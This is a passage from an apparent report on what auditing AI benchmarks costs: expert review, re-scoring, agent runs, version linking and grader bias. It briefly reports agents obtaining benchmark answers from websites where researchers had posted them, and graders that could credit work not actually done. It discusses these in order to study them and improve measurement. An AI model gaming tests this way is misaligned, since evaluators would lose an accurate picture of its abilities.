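where K is the number of flagged items, r the number of experts who read each one, h the hours each expert spends on it, and w the hourly pay. The size of the benchmark and of the model pool affect this cost only through the number of flags.

Repairing R items costs R × h′ × w, where h′ is the number of hours per repair. Testing a repair with the known-correct solution adds little to this cost.

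Re-scoring the stored answers to the repaired items costs R × M × T × g, where g is the cost of grading one answer. If the models have to answer those items again, the cost is R × M × T × c, or R/N of the cost of a full run.

Re-scoring is almost free when the grader is a short program, but not when the grader is a large model. In the PaperBench benchmark, agents reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, and grading one agent's work costs $1,320, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). At that price, grading the stored work of 70 agents again would cost $92,400.

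### Two illustrative budgets

The following figures are invented. One benchmark has 1,000 short questions, which each model answers once at 1 cent per answer. The other has 100 agent tasks, which each agent attempts five times at $2 per attempt. Each audit adds eight new models to 62 whose results are already stored, and produces 50 flags. Five experts spend an hour on each flag at $100 an hour and confirm half of the flags. Repairing a question takes one hour, and repairing an agent task takes four.

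| Cost | 1,000 short questions | 100 agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Running the eight new models | $80 | $8,000 |
| Running all 70 models instead | $700 | $70,000 |
| Expert review of 50 flags | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Repairing 25 items | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Running the repaired items on all 70 models | $18 | $17,500 |
| Total if old results are kept | about $27,600 | $60,500 |
| Total with a full run | about $28,200 | $122,500 |

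For the short questions, expert review makes up about 90% of the total cost whether the audit does a full run or keeps the old results, so a full run adds little. For the agent tasks, a full run is the largest cost. Keeping the old results halves the total and leaves expert review as the largest cost.

The review figure is also the easiest to change. If one expert reads each short question in ten minutes, 50 flags cost about $830 instead of $25,000, and a full run at $700 would cost nearly as much as the review. For agent tasks, the number of attempts matters more. An auditor who only wants to find suspect tasks could run each agent once per task, which would cut the cost of a full run from $70,000 to $14,000, although a single failure may be bad luck.

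The safeguards add to these costs. Running three reference models at each audit costs $30 for the short questions and $3,000 for the agent tasks. Planting hidden test items for the reviewers costs much more. In the illustrative year described earlier, five experts read each of the 77 flagged items, at a cost of $38,500, and each of the 80 planted ones, at a cost of $40,000. A maintainer on a small budget could plant items in one audit a year instead of four. Keeping a record of cleared items saved about $9,000 that year by sparing the experts about 18 items.

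### What large evaluations have cost

The assumed $2 per attempt is close to what evaluators have paid. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that they spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, an average of $1.84 per attempt. Costs differed widely between benchmarks. Running one agent on ScienceAgentBench cost $13 on average, while running one on Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, cost more than $450. The team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000.

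The leaderboard, known as HAL, has since grown. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 attempts with 54 models, but only nine of those models have results on all nine benchmarks. The paper attributes the many missing model-benchmark combinations to the expense of running agents. An auditor who downloads these results gets a response matrix with large gaps.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent on eight of the HAL benchmarks at about $800, and the total for 242 runs at about $46,000. The $46,000 total covers the same leaderboard as HAL's original figure, after HAL had added more runs, so it doesn't confirm that figure, although Hugging Face describes it as an independent reproduction of HAL's costs.

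*EarlyEval* (2026) compares three leading models using more recent measurements from the OpenHands Index, a leaderboard that records what software agents cost to run. One pass through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars. One pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, whose tasks also involve images, costs more than $1,000 for two of the models and more than $2,200 for the third.

Hugging Face collected costs for a wider range of benchmarks in April 2026. Each figure is for one agent going through the benchmark once.

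| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19–$77 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software repairs | $4–$1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 web-browsing tasks | $5–$1,610 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web search and other tools | $7.80–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | about $9,500 |

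At the PaperBench price, adding eight agents would cost $76,000, and a pool of 70 would cost $665,000. Nobody is likely to audit a benchmark this expensive with the 60 to 80 models that Truong and colleagues recommend. Its maintainers will have to use a handful of agents and read their work closely.

Auditors can also save money because strong agents often cost much less than the most expensive ones. On Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 to run Claude Sonnet 4 with one agent program and $171 to run GPT-5 with another, and the cheaper combination scored two percentage points higher.

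Companies that run leaderboards face these costs whenever they change a test, because they have to run every model they want to keep in the ranking on the new parts. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists the average cost per task of running each model on the company's Intelligence Index, a score that combines several benchmarks. In September 2026 the company announced two new versions of the index three days apart. The later one replaced one benchmark and moved to a newer version of Terminal-Bench.

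Evaluation was already expensive in 2022, when Stanford released HELM. Running one commercial model on it cost between $85 and $10,926, and each open model needed 540 to 4,200 hours of processor time. Hugging Face puts the total for 30 models at roughly $100,000. That spending later made a cheap audit possible, because Truong and colleagues took all the model answers they used from the HELM leaderboard. Their statistical analysis of a benchmark with about 1,000 questions takes one minute.

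### Falling prices and rising standards

The assumed cost of 1 cent per short question is more doubtful than the $2 per agent attempt. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question on GPQA Diamond in early 2025, at a setting that scored 75%. At that price, testing eight new models on 1,000 questions would cost $2,400, and a full run of 70 models would cost $21,000, nearly as much as the expert review.

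Prices have fallen quickly since then. Roodman (2026) finds in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. This helps most with the weaker models in a pool, where the auditor needs a range of ability and can choose cheap new models. It helps less with the strongest models, which find the most faults and usually cost the most. Experts' pay is not falling nearly as fast, so expert review will probably take up a growing share of audit budgets.

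Demands for reliability, however, raise costs. Hugging Face calculates that running every HAL evaluation eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. HAL has paused evaluating new models while it works on reliability. This work may make its scores more trustworthy, but auditors who depend on its data will have results for fewer new models.

Some of the money is also spent on runs whose results nobody can use. After paying for their runs, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that one agent program's instructions included examples from the benchmark, so they had to discard its results. Doing a short trial run and reading the agent's records before the full run would cost much less than finding such a fault afterwards.

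The formulas leave out the work of setting up a benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues say setup could take a person-week before they built shared software for it. At $100 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $4,000, half as much as running the eight new agents in the example. The maintainer pays this once, unless a company changes how its models accept requests. For example, several of HAL's agent programs stopped working when OpenAI removed one setting from o3 and o4-mini.

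### How much work expert review takes

OpenAI's two audits show how much work a thorough review involves. The number of reviews in the table is the number of tasks times the number of engineers who read each one. It excludes OpenAI's follow-up checks of reported faults and disagreements.

| Review | Tasks | Engineers per task | Reviews | Cost at one hour and $100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks for SWE-bench Verified, 2024 | 1,699 | 3 | 5,097 | $509,700 |
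| Auditing SWE-bench Verified, 2026 | 138 | at least 6 | at least 828 | at least $82,800 |
| Auditing SWE-Bench Pro, 2026 | 286 | 5 | 1,430 | $143,000 |

The last column only illustrates the scale, because OpenAI has not published how long the reviews took or what it paid. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers took part in the 2024 review, so each read about 55 tasks on average. For comparison, each of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks received three hours of human review before release, which adds up to 267 hours, or $26,700 at the same rate.

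Reviewing only flagged tasks saved OpenAI most of the reading. Reviewing all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified six times each would have taken 3,000 reviews instead of 828, and reviewing all 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro five times each would have taken 3,655 instead of 1,430. But OpenAI chose the 138 tasks it reviewed in SWE-bench Verified by running o3 on the benchmark 64 times. If each run costs several hundred dollars, as it does for the models in *EarlyEval*, an outside auditor would pay tens of thousands of dollars for the same flags.

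A maintainer with less money has to decide how many experts each item needs. If each expert judges 85% of the flagged items correctly and their mistakes are independent, one expert would misjudge 7.5 of 50 items on average, a majority of three about 3.0, and a majority of five about 1.3. At $100 per reading, going from one expert to three costs $10,000 and avoids about 4.5 mistakes, or roughly $2,200 per mistake. Going from three to five costs another $10,000 but avoids only 1.7, or nearly $6,000 per mistake. Real experts tend to misjudge the same items, so the extra readings probably prevent even fewer mistakes than these estimates.

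Audits cost less if extra experts read only the items that the first two disagree on. If two experts read all 50 items and disagree on 15, and three more then read those 15, the total is 145 readings, compared with 250 if all five read every item. That reduces the cost from $25,000 to $14,500. However, if the first two experts agree on a wrong answer, nobody else checks that item.

### Auditing benchmarks from saved runs

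The cheapest answers to audit are those that somebody has already paid for. Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, built an audit into VLMEvalKit, a widely used program for testing vision-language models, which take images as well as text. After an ordinary evaluation, the program reads the saved answers and runs six detectors on them:

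- whether models do any better with the image than without it
- whether most models disagree with the answer key
- how much the models agree with each other
- how many models answer each question correctly
- whether the correct option appears too often in one position
- whether two options are nearly the same

Only the image detector needs new answers, which come from running each model through the benchmark once more with the images removed. The researchers tested the program on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions whose makers had tried to exclude any that a model could answer without the image. They used three models, so the extra run took 4,500 answers, which would cost $45 at 1 cent each.

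On 303 questions (20.2%), the three models together did exactly as well without the image as with it. Most of these ties probably mean little, because 17.0% of questions still tied when the researchers randomly matched the answers given without images to other questions. The excess of 3.2 percentage points, or about 48 questions, is unlikely to be chance, but the test does not identify those questions. An expert would have to read all 303 to look for them. On 164 of the 303, every model was wrong both with and without the image, so those ties do not show that the image was unnecessary.

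The answer-key detector produced a shorter list of 134 questions. On each one, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and it differed from the key. Degtiarev and colleagues call these label-conflict candidates because nobody has reviewed them. Many may be mistakes the models share. When two of the three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after random matching. Having five experts spend an hour on each question would cost $67,000, while having one expert spend ten minutes on each would cost about $2,200. Either way, the review would cost far more than the $45 run.

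The method did not carry over to yes/no questions. The researchers tried it on HallusionBench, which has 951 of them, many built around visual illusions. The program looks for option letters, so it could not check any of the answers against the key. With only two options, models would also agree by chance much more often. The image detector did no better than chance at identifying the questions designed to depend on the image.

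Saved answers need careful handling even in the format the detectors were designed for. An earlier version of the program mistakenly copied correct answers from the answer key into the models' answers, which reduced the number of label-conflict candidates from 134 to 12. Without images, GPT-5 nano gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions, so part of the extra run produced no useful data. An audit with only three models is a good way to test such software but gives weak evidence about any single question.

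### Testing fewer questions

Many researchers have tried to make evaluation cheaper by testing models on only some of the questions. Hugging Face reports that HELM could be run with 100 to 200 times less computation and still rank the models in nearly the same order. The tinyBenchmarks method estimates a model's MMLU score from 100 questions instead of 14,000, with an error of about 2%. These methods work because many questions give the same information about which model is better.

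An audit needs each model's answers to the full benchmark, because answers to 100 questions provide no evidence about faults in the other 13,900. If every new model takes only the short version, more than 99% of the questions get no new answers, and errors that only newer models could expose stay hidden.

How much an audit loses depends on which questions the maintainer drops. In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) drop most of the easy questions, which seven strong open models all answer correctly with high confidence. They also drop questions that the models can answer from the options alone, and some that closely resemble others. This shortened three benchmarks by 48% on average and hardly changed the rankings. Wrong answer keys should be rare among the easy questions, because strong models agree with the key on them.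 Gupta and colleagues keep a random tenth of these questions, which would let a maintainer notice if new models started to fail them.

For agent benchmarks, Hugging Face describes a rule that keeps only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. The rule cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and preserves the rankings, but it is much less suitable for auditing. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the five tasks whose tests had mostly been rejecting valid work all had pass rates of 15% or less. Under this rule, no new agent would have attempted those tasks, and they would have permanently appeared to be very hard.

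*EarlyEval* saves money in another way, by predicting from the first part of an agent's attempt whether it will succeed and then stopping it. The rankings and success rates stay close to those from full runs. These predictions are poorly suited to audits, though, because an agent heading for a correct solution may look successful even when the test would wrongly reject it. Stopping the attempt also leaves reviewers without the finished work they would need to find the faulty test.

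Methods that find suspect questions can also choose questions for a shorter test. Hu and colleagues chose questions using their BSDProbe profiles and separated models 17.9% better, on average, than the best competing method for each benchmark. The profiles are expensive to make because six models answer every question 20 times. At 1 cent per answer, that costs $1,200 for 1,000 questions, compared with $700 to run 70 models once. For 100 agent tasks at $2 per attempt, it would cost $24,000.

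Truong and colleagues suggest that future work could reduce the cost of answers by choosing the most informative questions for each new model. A maintainer could already use a simpler method. Suppose that 30 of the 100 agent tasks are unsolved, recently repaired or under suspicion. Each new agent attempts those 30 and a random 20 of the other 70, which halves the cost from $8,000 to $4,000. With eight new agents, each of the other 70 tasks is attempted by an average of about 2.3 agents, and only about five tasks are not attempted at all. The random sample also lets the maintainer estimate each agent's score on the full benchmark, with a wider margin of error.

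### Sharing answers and sorting flags with a model

Reusing public response data is a better way for auditors to save money than shortening benchmarks, because the data covers every question. Hugging Face argues that companies, universities and auditors keep paying for the same evaluations because most of them publish only a final score. Every Eval Ever, which it supports, provides a common format for sharing results. Hugging Face also claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shortening benchmarks combined. That is doubtful for agent benchmarks, since using a result twice halves the cost and the 30–70% rule already saves at least that much.

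A maintainer who shares results has to decide how much to publish. A table of ones and zeros is enough to compute the correlation statistics and reveals nothing about the questions. Auditors need the full answers to find grading faults, but publishing those answers can reveal solutions to future models. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which agents obtained a benchmark's correct answers from websites where researchers had posted them. A maintainer could publish the table and give the full answers only to auditors who agree to keep them private.

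Full records of agents' attempts can reveal faults that scores do not. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 such records. On three benchmarks, agents had met an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. In AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, an instruction not to guess had led some models to withhold correct answers they had found. The auditors discovered this without running the agents again.

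A language model can also read the flagged items before the experts do. Assuming a price of $1 per item, reading 50 flagged items would cost $50. If the model's notes halved the time experts need, the review in the example would cost $12,500 less. The saving is largest for grading faults. Letting the model dismiss flags on its own would save more, but it could dismiss real faults. Guo found that a pair of strong models caught only one of 14 wrong labels in one sample of difficult photographs. It would be safer to let the model sort the flagged items and have one expert read a sample of those it marks as sound.

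### Models that nobody can run again

The budgets assume that all 70 models are still available, which is often false. Once a company withdraws a model, auditors can no longer get its answers to repaired questions at any price. If 20 of the 70 are gone, each repaired question has results from at most 50 models, and each year's repairs add more missing results.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice. Services that offer models from several providers may also run compressed versions under the same name. A maintainer who pays for a full run may therefore get answers from a slightly different model, which is another reason to store the original answers with the date, settings and provider.

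Storing audit records costs very little compared with producing them. The HAL records cost $40,000 to produce and contain about 2.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That is roughly ten gigabytes of text, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The maintainer should keep the models' answers as well as the marks, because re-scoring under a corrected key requires the answers.

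### Who pays, and what else the money could buy

Charities, universities, governments and AI companies all pay for this work. HAL received money from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes, and OpenAI gave HAL free use of its models. The team behind the GSM8K findings lists US government agencies and foundations among its supporters, along with OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI carried out its two coding audits itself. Epoch AI now reviews other organisations' benchmarks but has not published what a review costs.

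Free use of models is of limited help because it doesn't cover expert review, which is about 90% of the cost in the short-question example. A research group with plenty of credits but no money for experts can produce a long list of flagged questions that nobody checks. Free use also covers only the donor's own models, so it can tilt the pool of models towards one company.

Cost also limits who can check the companies' claims. Hugging Face argues that universities, government safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits when evaluating leading agents. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that security benchmarks are becoming too expensive for testers to build because larger tests need more computing power. Some testers also get only days with a new model before its release, down from weeks. That leaves little time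 for experts to review suspect tasks, which is a reason to audit a benchmark before a new model arrives.

One fair arrangement would be for any company that quotes a benchmark score to run its model on every item and give the answers to the maintainer. At the prices in the example, this would cost the company $10 for the short questions or $1,000 for the agent tasks. Independent funders could then pay the experts, whose judgements matter most and who should not depend on a company with a score at stake. The maintainer would still have to repeat a few runs to check the answers.

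The audit money could instead pay for new questions. Suppose that writing and checking a question takes five expert hours, or $500. The $27,600 spent auditing the short questions would then pay for about 55 new ones. If 50 of the original 1,000 questions are invalid, the audit lowers the invalid share from 5% to 2.5% by repairing 25 of them. Adding 55 flawless questions would lower it only to 4.7%. Reaching 2.5% that way would take 1,000 flawless questions and cost $500,000.

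Money is better spent on new questions than on an audit when the leading models already answer nearly all the valid questions correctly. Auditing such a benchmark would leave only valid questions, on which every leading model would score close to 100%. But new questions have faults too. If 5% of them are invalid, as in the original set, adding more won't lower the overall share of invalid questions, and the maintainer will still have to pay for an audit.

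## Comparing scores before and after a correction

After a maintainer corrects some of a benchmark's questions, all earlier scores come from a slightly different test. How fully the maintainer can update those scores depends on the kind of correction.

### What each kind of correction does to an old score

Suppose model A got 82 of a benchmark's 100 questions right and model B got 80. The table shows three corrections, each starting from those scores.

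| Correction | What the models had done | New score of A | New score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer keys for three questions | B had given the true answer to all three. A had given it to one, matched the wrong key on another and missed the third either way | 82% | 83% |
| New wording for three questions | Both had failed the old wording. A now solves two of the three, but nobody can run B any more | 84% | 80–83% |
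| Removal of five questions | A had passed four of them and B one | 82.1% | 83.2% |

Re-scoring the stored answers under the new keys reverses the order of A and B. When questions are reworded, the maintainer can only narrow B's score to a range, but here even the top of that range is below A's score.

Removal needs only the table of ones and zeros. If a model scores s on all N questions and s_r on the n that go, its average changes by

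n(s − s_r) / (N − n)

The average therefore rises whenever a model did worse on the removed questions than on the rest, whether or not those questions were faulty.

The medical audit by Nananukul and Kejriwal created all three kinds of work. Of the 125 questions with upheld flags, 22 had a wrong key, three had an outdated key, 37 had a second, equally defensible option, and 63 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed. A maintainer who accepted these verdicts could re-score 62 of the questions from stored answers, by replacing the key on 25 and accepting two options on 37. The other 63 would have to be reworded and run again, or removed. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all 125.

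### How far corrections have moved rankings

That removal raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three percentage points. The only change in their order was that DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had tied at 86.83%, moved to 89.87% for Flash and 89.56% for Pro. These percentages imply that Flash had earned 19 points on the removed questions and Pro 28, so Pro's score rose less.

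Most of the rise came from removing 65 questions that every model had missed. Removing only those would have raised the two DeepSeek models' scores by 1.9 points. Removing 65 sound questions that were too hard for any of the models would have had the same effect, so the higher scores do not show that the questions were flagged correctly.

On GSM8K, by contrast, the revision moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second-highest. Truong and colleagues report this in one sentence and don't give the scores, but it is plausible because the models made so few errors on GSM8K that a handful of answers could move a model several places in the ranking.

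Two models can swap ranks only if their gains from the correction differ by more than the original gap between their scores. In the medical audit, the gains differed by about a point at most, while the twelve scores ran from roughly 65% to 88%, so only models with nearly equal scores could have swapped. The repairs to Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath also left the broad order mostly unchanged, so the GSM8K result seems specific to benchmarks where scores are near the maximum.

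Changing the grader can change how models rank even when the questions stay the same. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, cleaned Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. They edited 647 problems and set aside 247 that a grader could not fairly mark against a reference answer, such as proofs and problems with a missing figure. Five leading models answered the remaining 4,181. Two language models, Omni-Judge (the benchmark's original grader) and GPT-5 mini, then graded the answers. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place when GPT-5 mini was the grader. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge gave Gemini 3 Pro a score 12.0 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but gave Kimi K2 Thinking a score 3.9 points higher.

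The two graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians read 100 of these. Excluding cases where the benchmark itself was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements they read, mostly because it treated equal expressions as different. That figure covers only GPT-5's answers, but it leaves little doubt that the other grader is more reliable.

The same 100 answers exposed 14 faults that the cleaning had missed. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer listed four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including 9 and 2. GPT-5 gave the general rule, but GPT-5 mini marked that answer wrong because it was told to trust the reference answer. Comparing an old grader's marks with a new one's is therefore an easy way to find suspect answer keys.

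### Numbered versions and stored answers

The simplest way to protect old scores is never to edit a benchmark in place. OSWorld, a set of tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer, was edited this way. In July 2025 its maintainers fixed more than 300 reported problems and tested models again. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) gave the corrected benchmark a new name but kept the task files at the old address. Epoch AI found that this update affected most of the task instructions and that the maintainers had changed about 10% of them since. As a result, two people who downloaded "OSWorld" a few months apart may have run noticeably different tests.

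On its *OSWorld* page, XLANG Lab tells anyone running the latest version to compare their scores with the new results. It also accepts runs of either all 369 tasks or the 361 that remain without eight optional ones. An agent that solves 300 of the 361 and none of the optional eight scores 83.1% on the shorter list and 81.3% on the full one.

The successor, *OSWorld 2.0*, freezes each release, but that helps only if the people who report scores keep to it. Steel.dev, a company that tracks published results, warns that the June and August 2026 releases differ in both tasks and grading, but its table still has to mix them. The top entry, 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, comes from a run with tasks and grading modified by Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% covers only the tasks that work offline. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.3% with standard tool calls and 54.8% when it could send them in batches. That 5.5-point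 difference is larger than the gap between the second and seventh entries in the table. A score therefore needs to be reported with the task subset, the grader and the agent's settings as well as the version number.

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, recommend giving every version a DOI, a permanent identifier like those of journal articles, and showing the version wherever the benchmark's name appears. They would assume that any test dated before a version change used the previous version. This rule is sensible for old scores but less helpful for new ones, since some people keep running an old copy for months.

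A dated public log is also useful, partly because it helps readers spot missing comparisons. Android Developers (2026) keep one for Android Bench, a programming benchmark. They archived seven models on 9 June 2026 and moved the benchmark to a new framework, Harbor, on 8 July. Unless somebody runs the archived models under Harbor, readers cannot tell how much of the difference between them and later models is due to the framework. It would be safer to change the framework before archiving the models.

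When a correction only removes tasks, outsiders can recalculate the averages from a public response matrix. Stanford AIMS Lab hosts one for *OSWorld 2.0*, covering all 108 tasks and eight models. Steel.dev, however, ranks agents by partial score, the share of a task's checkpoints that an agent reaches. These scores can't be recalculated from the matrix because it records only whether an agent completed each task.

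For some months after a correction, a maintainer can report scores on both versions of the benchmark. Each model needs to attempt the unchanged tasks only once, so if 25 of 100 tasks have changed, it makes 125 attempts instead of 200. The results from models tested on both versions also provide the data for linking the two sets of scores.

### Linking two versions

Linking means estimating what a model would have scored on a version of a benchmark it was never run on. Suppose a new version keeps 80 of 100 questions and repairs the other 20. An old model that nobody can run any more had solved 56 of the 80 unchanged questions and 4 of the 20 faulty ones, for a published score of 60%.

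The safest method is to compare old and new models only on the 80 unchanged questions, where the old model scored 70%. This needs no statistical model, but it does not give a score on the new version. To estimate that score, the maintainer can use the Rasch model, in which the probability of success is σ(θ − z). To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that all 80 unchanged questions have a difficulty of 0 and that the 20 repaired ones share a single difficulty.

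1. The old model solved 70% of the unchanged questions, so its ability is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85.
2. A group of newer models solves 80% of the unchanged questions, so their ability is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39.
3. The same newer models solve 65% of the repaired questions. That requires θ − z = ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, so the repaired questions have a difficulty of 1.39 − 0.62 = 0.77.
4. The old model's chance on a repaired question is σ(0.85 − 0.77), or 52%, which comes to 10.4 of the 20.
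5. Its linked score is 56 + 10.4 out of 100, or about 66%.

If the assumptions hold, the published 60% understated the old model's score by about six points. Even then, 66% is an estimate, and chance could easily have put the real result five points higher or lower.

The unchanged questions must be as hard for the newer models as they were for the old one, so a leaked answer or a different agent program would invalidate the link. The repaired questions must test the same ability as the others. The relation found among newer models must also hold for the old one, which is least certain when the old model is much weaker than every model tested on the repaired questions.

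If no questions carry over, the maintainer has to rely on models that took both versions. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried this with the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Costa took the seven systems with a horizon under both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's method and fitted

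g(new score) = α + β g(old score)

where g is the logarithm. A slope β of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor. The fitted slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Two systems whose horizons differ tenfold under version 1.0 would then differ about 16-fold under version 1.1, or anywhere from 10- to 25-fold given the interval. Leaving out any one of the seven systems kept the slope between 1.13 and 1.28, so no single system explains the result.

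The answer can also depend on the choice of g. For six systems with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 1.31 with plain percentages but 0.98 with log-odds. Percentage scores have little room to grow near the top of the scale, and log-odds stretch out that range. Costa treats this comparison only as a stress test, because MMLU-Pro changed the questions and the number of options as well as the difficulty.

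Links based on so few systems are weak. Costa calculates that either link would reliably detect a slope's difference from 1 only if that difference were about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 common systems with a similar spread of scores. Choosing systems from the full range of ability lowers that number, so a maintainer should keep a few weak models running even after they have dropped off the leaderboard.

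### Trend lines and forecasts

The objection that frequent corrections break trend lines is partly right, as the METR link shows. Suppose the time horizon doubles every six months under the old version, and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach ten times its present value under the new one. Joining the two series as if the slope were 1 gives about 20 months. A slope of 1.206 gives about 16.5 months, and its confidence interval alone gives a range of 14 to 19.5 months.

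Each additional link adds error. The METR slope has a standard error of about 6%. Quarterly releases would create four such links a year, and the chain would have a standard error of about 12% if the errors were independent. This is another reason to publish corrections only once a year. Keeping the old version available also lets forecasters extend the old line for as long as somebody runs new models on that version.

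Costa found other weaknesses in the evidence for forecasts besides version changes. The audit covers 62 AI systems and the public record up to 12 August 2026. Only seven systems had both a METR time horizon and an estimate of the computing power used in training, so there is very little data for a forecast that links the two. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's programme and share tasks and methods, so an error in those tasks or methods could affect all 52.

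Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis, so these shares do not describe AI evaluation as a whole. Companies may also have much better private data. Costa leaves open that forecasting can work, but asks forecasters to name the benchmark version, show how they linked it to earlier ones, and test their method on past data that includes a version change. This seems modest, given that ignoring one link moved the date in the example by more than three months.

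### Why corrected scores tend to rise

Most audits start from the questions that models fail, so they miss undeserved passes. Suppose a model passes 800 of 1,000 tasks, but 30 of its failures are unfair and 30 of its passes are undeserved. Its measured score of 80% happens to be right. An audit of the failures alone would raise the score to 83% and make it less accurate.

Vendrow and colleagues reviewed only questions that at least one model got wrong, so they call their fault counts lower bounds. Their review would miss an ambiguous question if every model interpreted it as its author did, or a question with a wrong answer key if every model gave the same wrong answer as the key.

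The obvious safeguard is to audit a random sample of passes as well. In the example, 100 randomly chosen passes would contain about four undeserved ones, and the chance of finding none is only 2%. But a reviewer who found four could conclude only that the full 800 contain between 9 and 79. The sample shows that the grader is too lenient and roughly by how much, but not which of the remaining passes are undeserved.

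Nananukul and Kejriwal included such a sample. Their auditor checked 60 of the 1,448 questions that all twelve models had answered correctly and flagged none. This rules out a high rate of faults among the 1,448, but is still consistent with a rate of just under 5%, or about 70 questions.

For agent tasks, a targeted search finds more errors than a random sample. *OSWorld 2.0* checks before release for graders that give too much credit or too little. In one example, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but a grader that checks only the places along the way would also accept a driving route. To find such gaps, coding agents write tests that try to earn credit without doing the work, and people read the records of agents' attempts. A separate check looks for correct solutions that the grader marks down, for instance over a harmless formatting difference. An audit that includes both searches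 can therefore raise or lower scores.

### Auditors with a stake in the result

A model that judges answer keys may prefer answers like its own. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite evidence that language models can favour text written by themselves or by similar models. To guard against this, they chose an auditor that was not one of the models being tested, hid those models' answers, and had a second reviewer defend each key. They also shuffled the 612 questions so that the auditor could not tell which ones the models had failed, and made it choose its own answer before rating the key. After the second review, 125 of the 136 flags from the first pass remained.

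Blinding prevents an auditor from siding with a model it recognises, but not from making the same mistakes as the models under test. Strong models' errors overlap a good deal, so a blinded auditor can reach the same wrong answer independently, and so can the second reviewer. Only a person who knows the subject, or a source outside the models, can settle such a case.

Omni-MATH-2 provides a small test of whether a grader favours models from its own developer. Ballon and colleagues found that replacing Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, hardly changed GPT-5's score and raised the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A grader biased towards OpenAI's models should have helped GPT-5. Grading mathematics requires little subjective judgement, however, so this result is weak evidence about grading essays or safety benchmarks. For those, a maintainer could have models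 from two companies audit the same items and compare which developers' models gain from each set of corrections.

Companies that audit benchmarks have a more direct interest, as in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. San Joaquin and colleagues add that these companies have little reason to retire a benchmark that makes their own models look good. Blinding the reviewers makes their individual verdicts fairer, but the company still chooses which benchmark to examine. A schedule set in advance by someone else would take that choice away from the company. San Joaquin and colleagues also propose a review board of independent experts and an appeals process with a named contact and a deadline.

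The easiest way to check a company's corrections is to publish scores on both versions, so readers can see who gained from them. Steel.dev lists no score under the official settings to compare with the modified run of Claude Fable 5.1, so readers cannot tell how much of its lead came from the changes, even if those were reasonable.

### When to retire a benchmark instead

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons to stop using a benchmark:

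- the best models have reached its ceiling
- models have memorised the answers
- a lopsided mix of answers lets models score well without the skill
- too many labels are wrong
- the task no longer matters
- an assumption behind the test no longer holds
- the meaning of its terms has changed

Some of these call for what they term partial deprecation, in which a maintainer releases a corrected version, for example with leaked questions removed or the answers rebalanced. Full retirement suits a benchmark that measures the wrong thing, because correcting the answer key would not fix that. Their example is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which requires a model to find one fact in a long text, whereas many real uses require it to gather several facts and reason about them.

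Whether wrong labels justify retiring a benchmark depends on how many there are and where they occur. MMLU's estimated error rate is 6.49% overall but 57% in the virology section. Dropping or rewriting that section and correcting the rest is better than retiring the whole benchmark. San Joaquin and colleagues set no numerical limits for any of their criteria.

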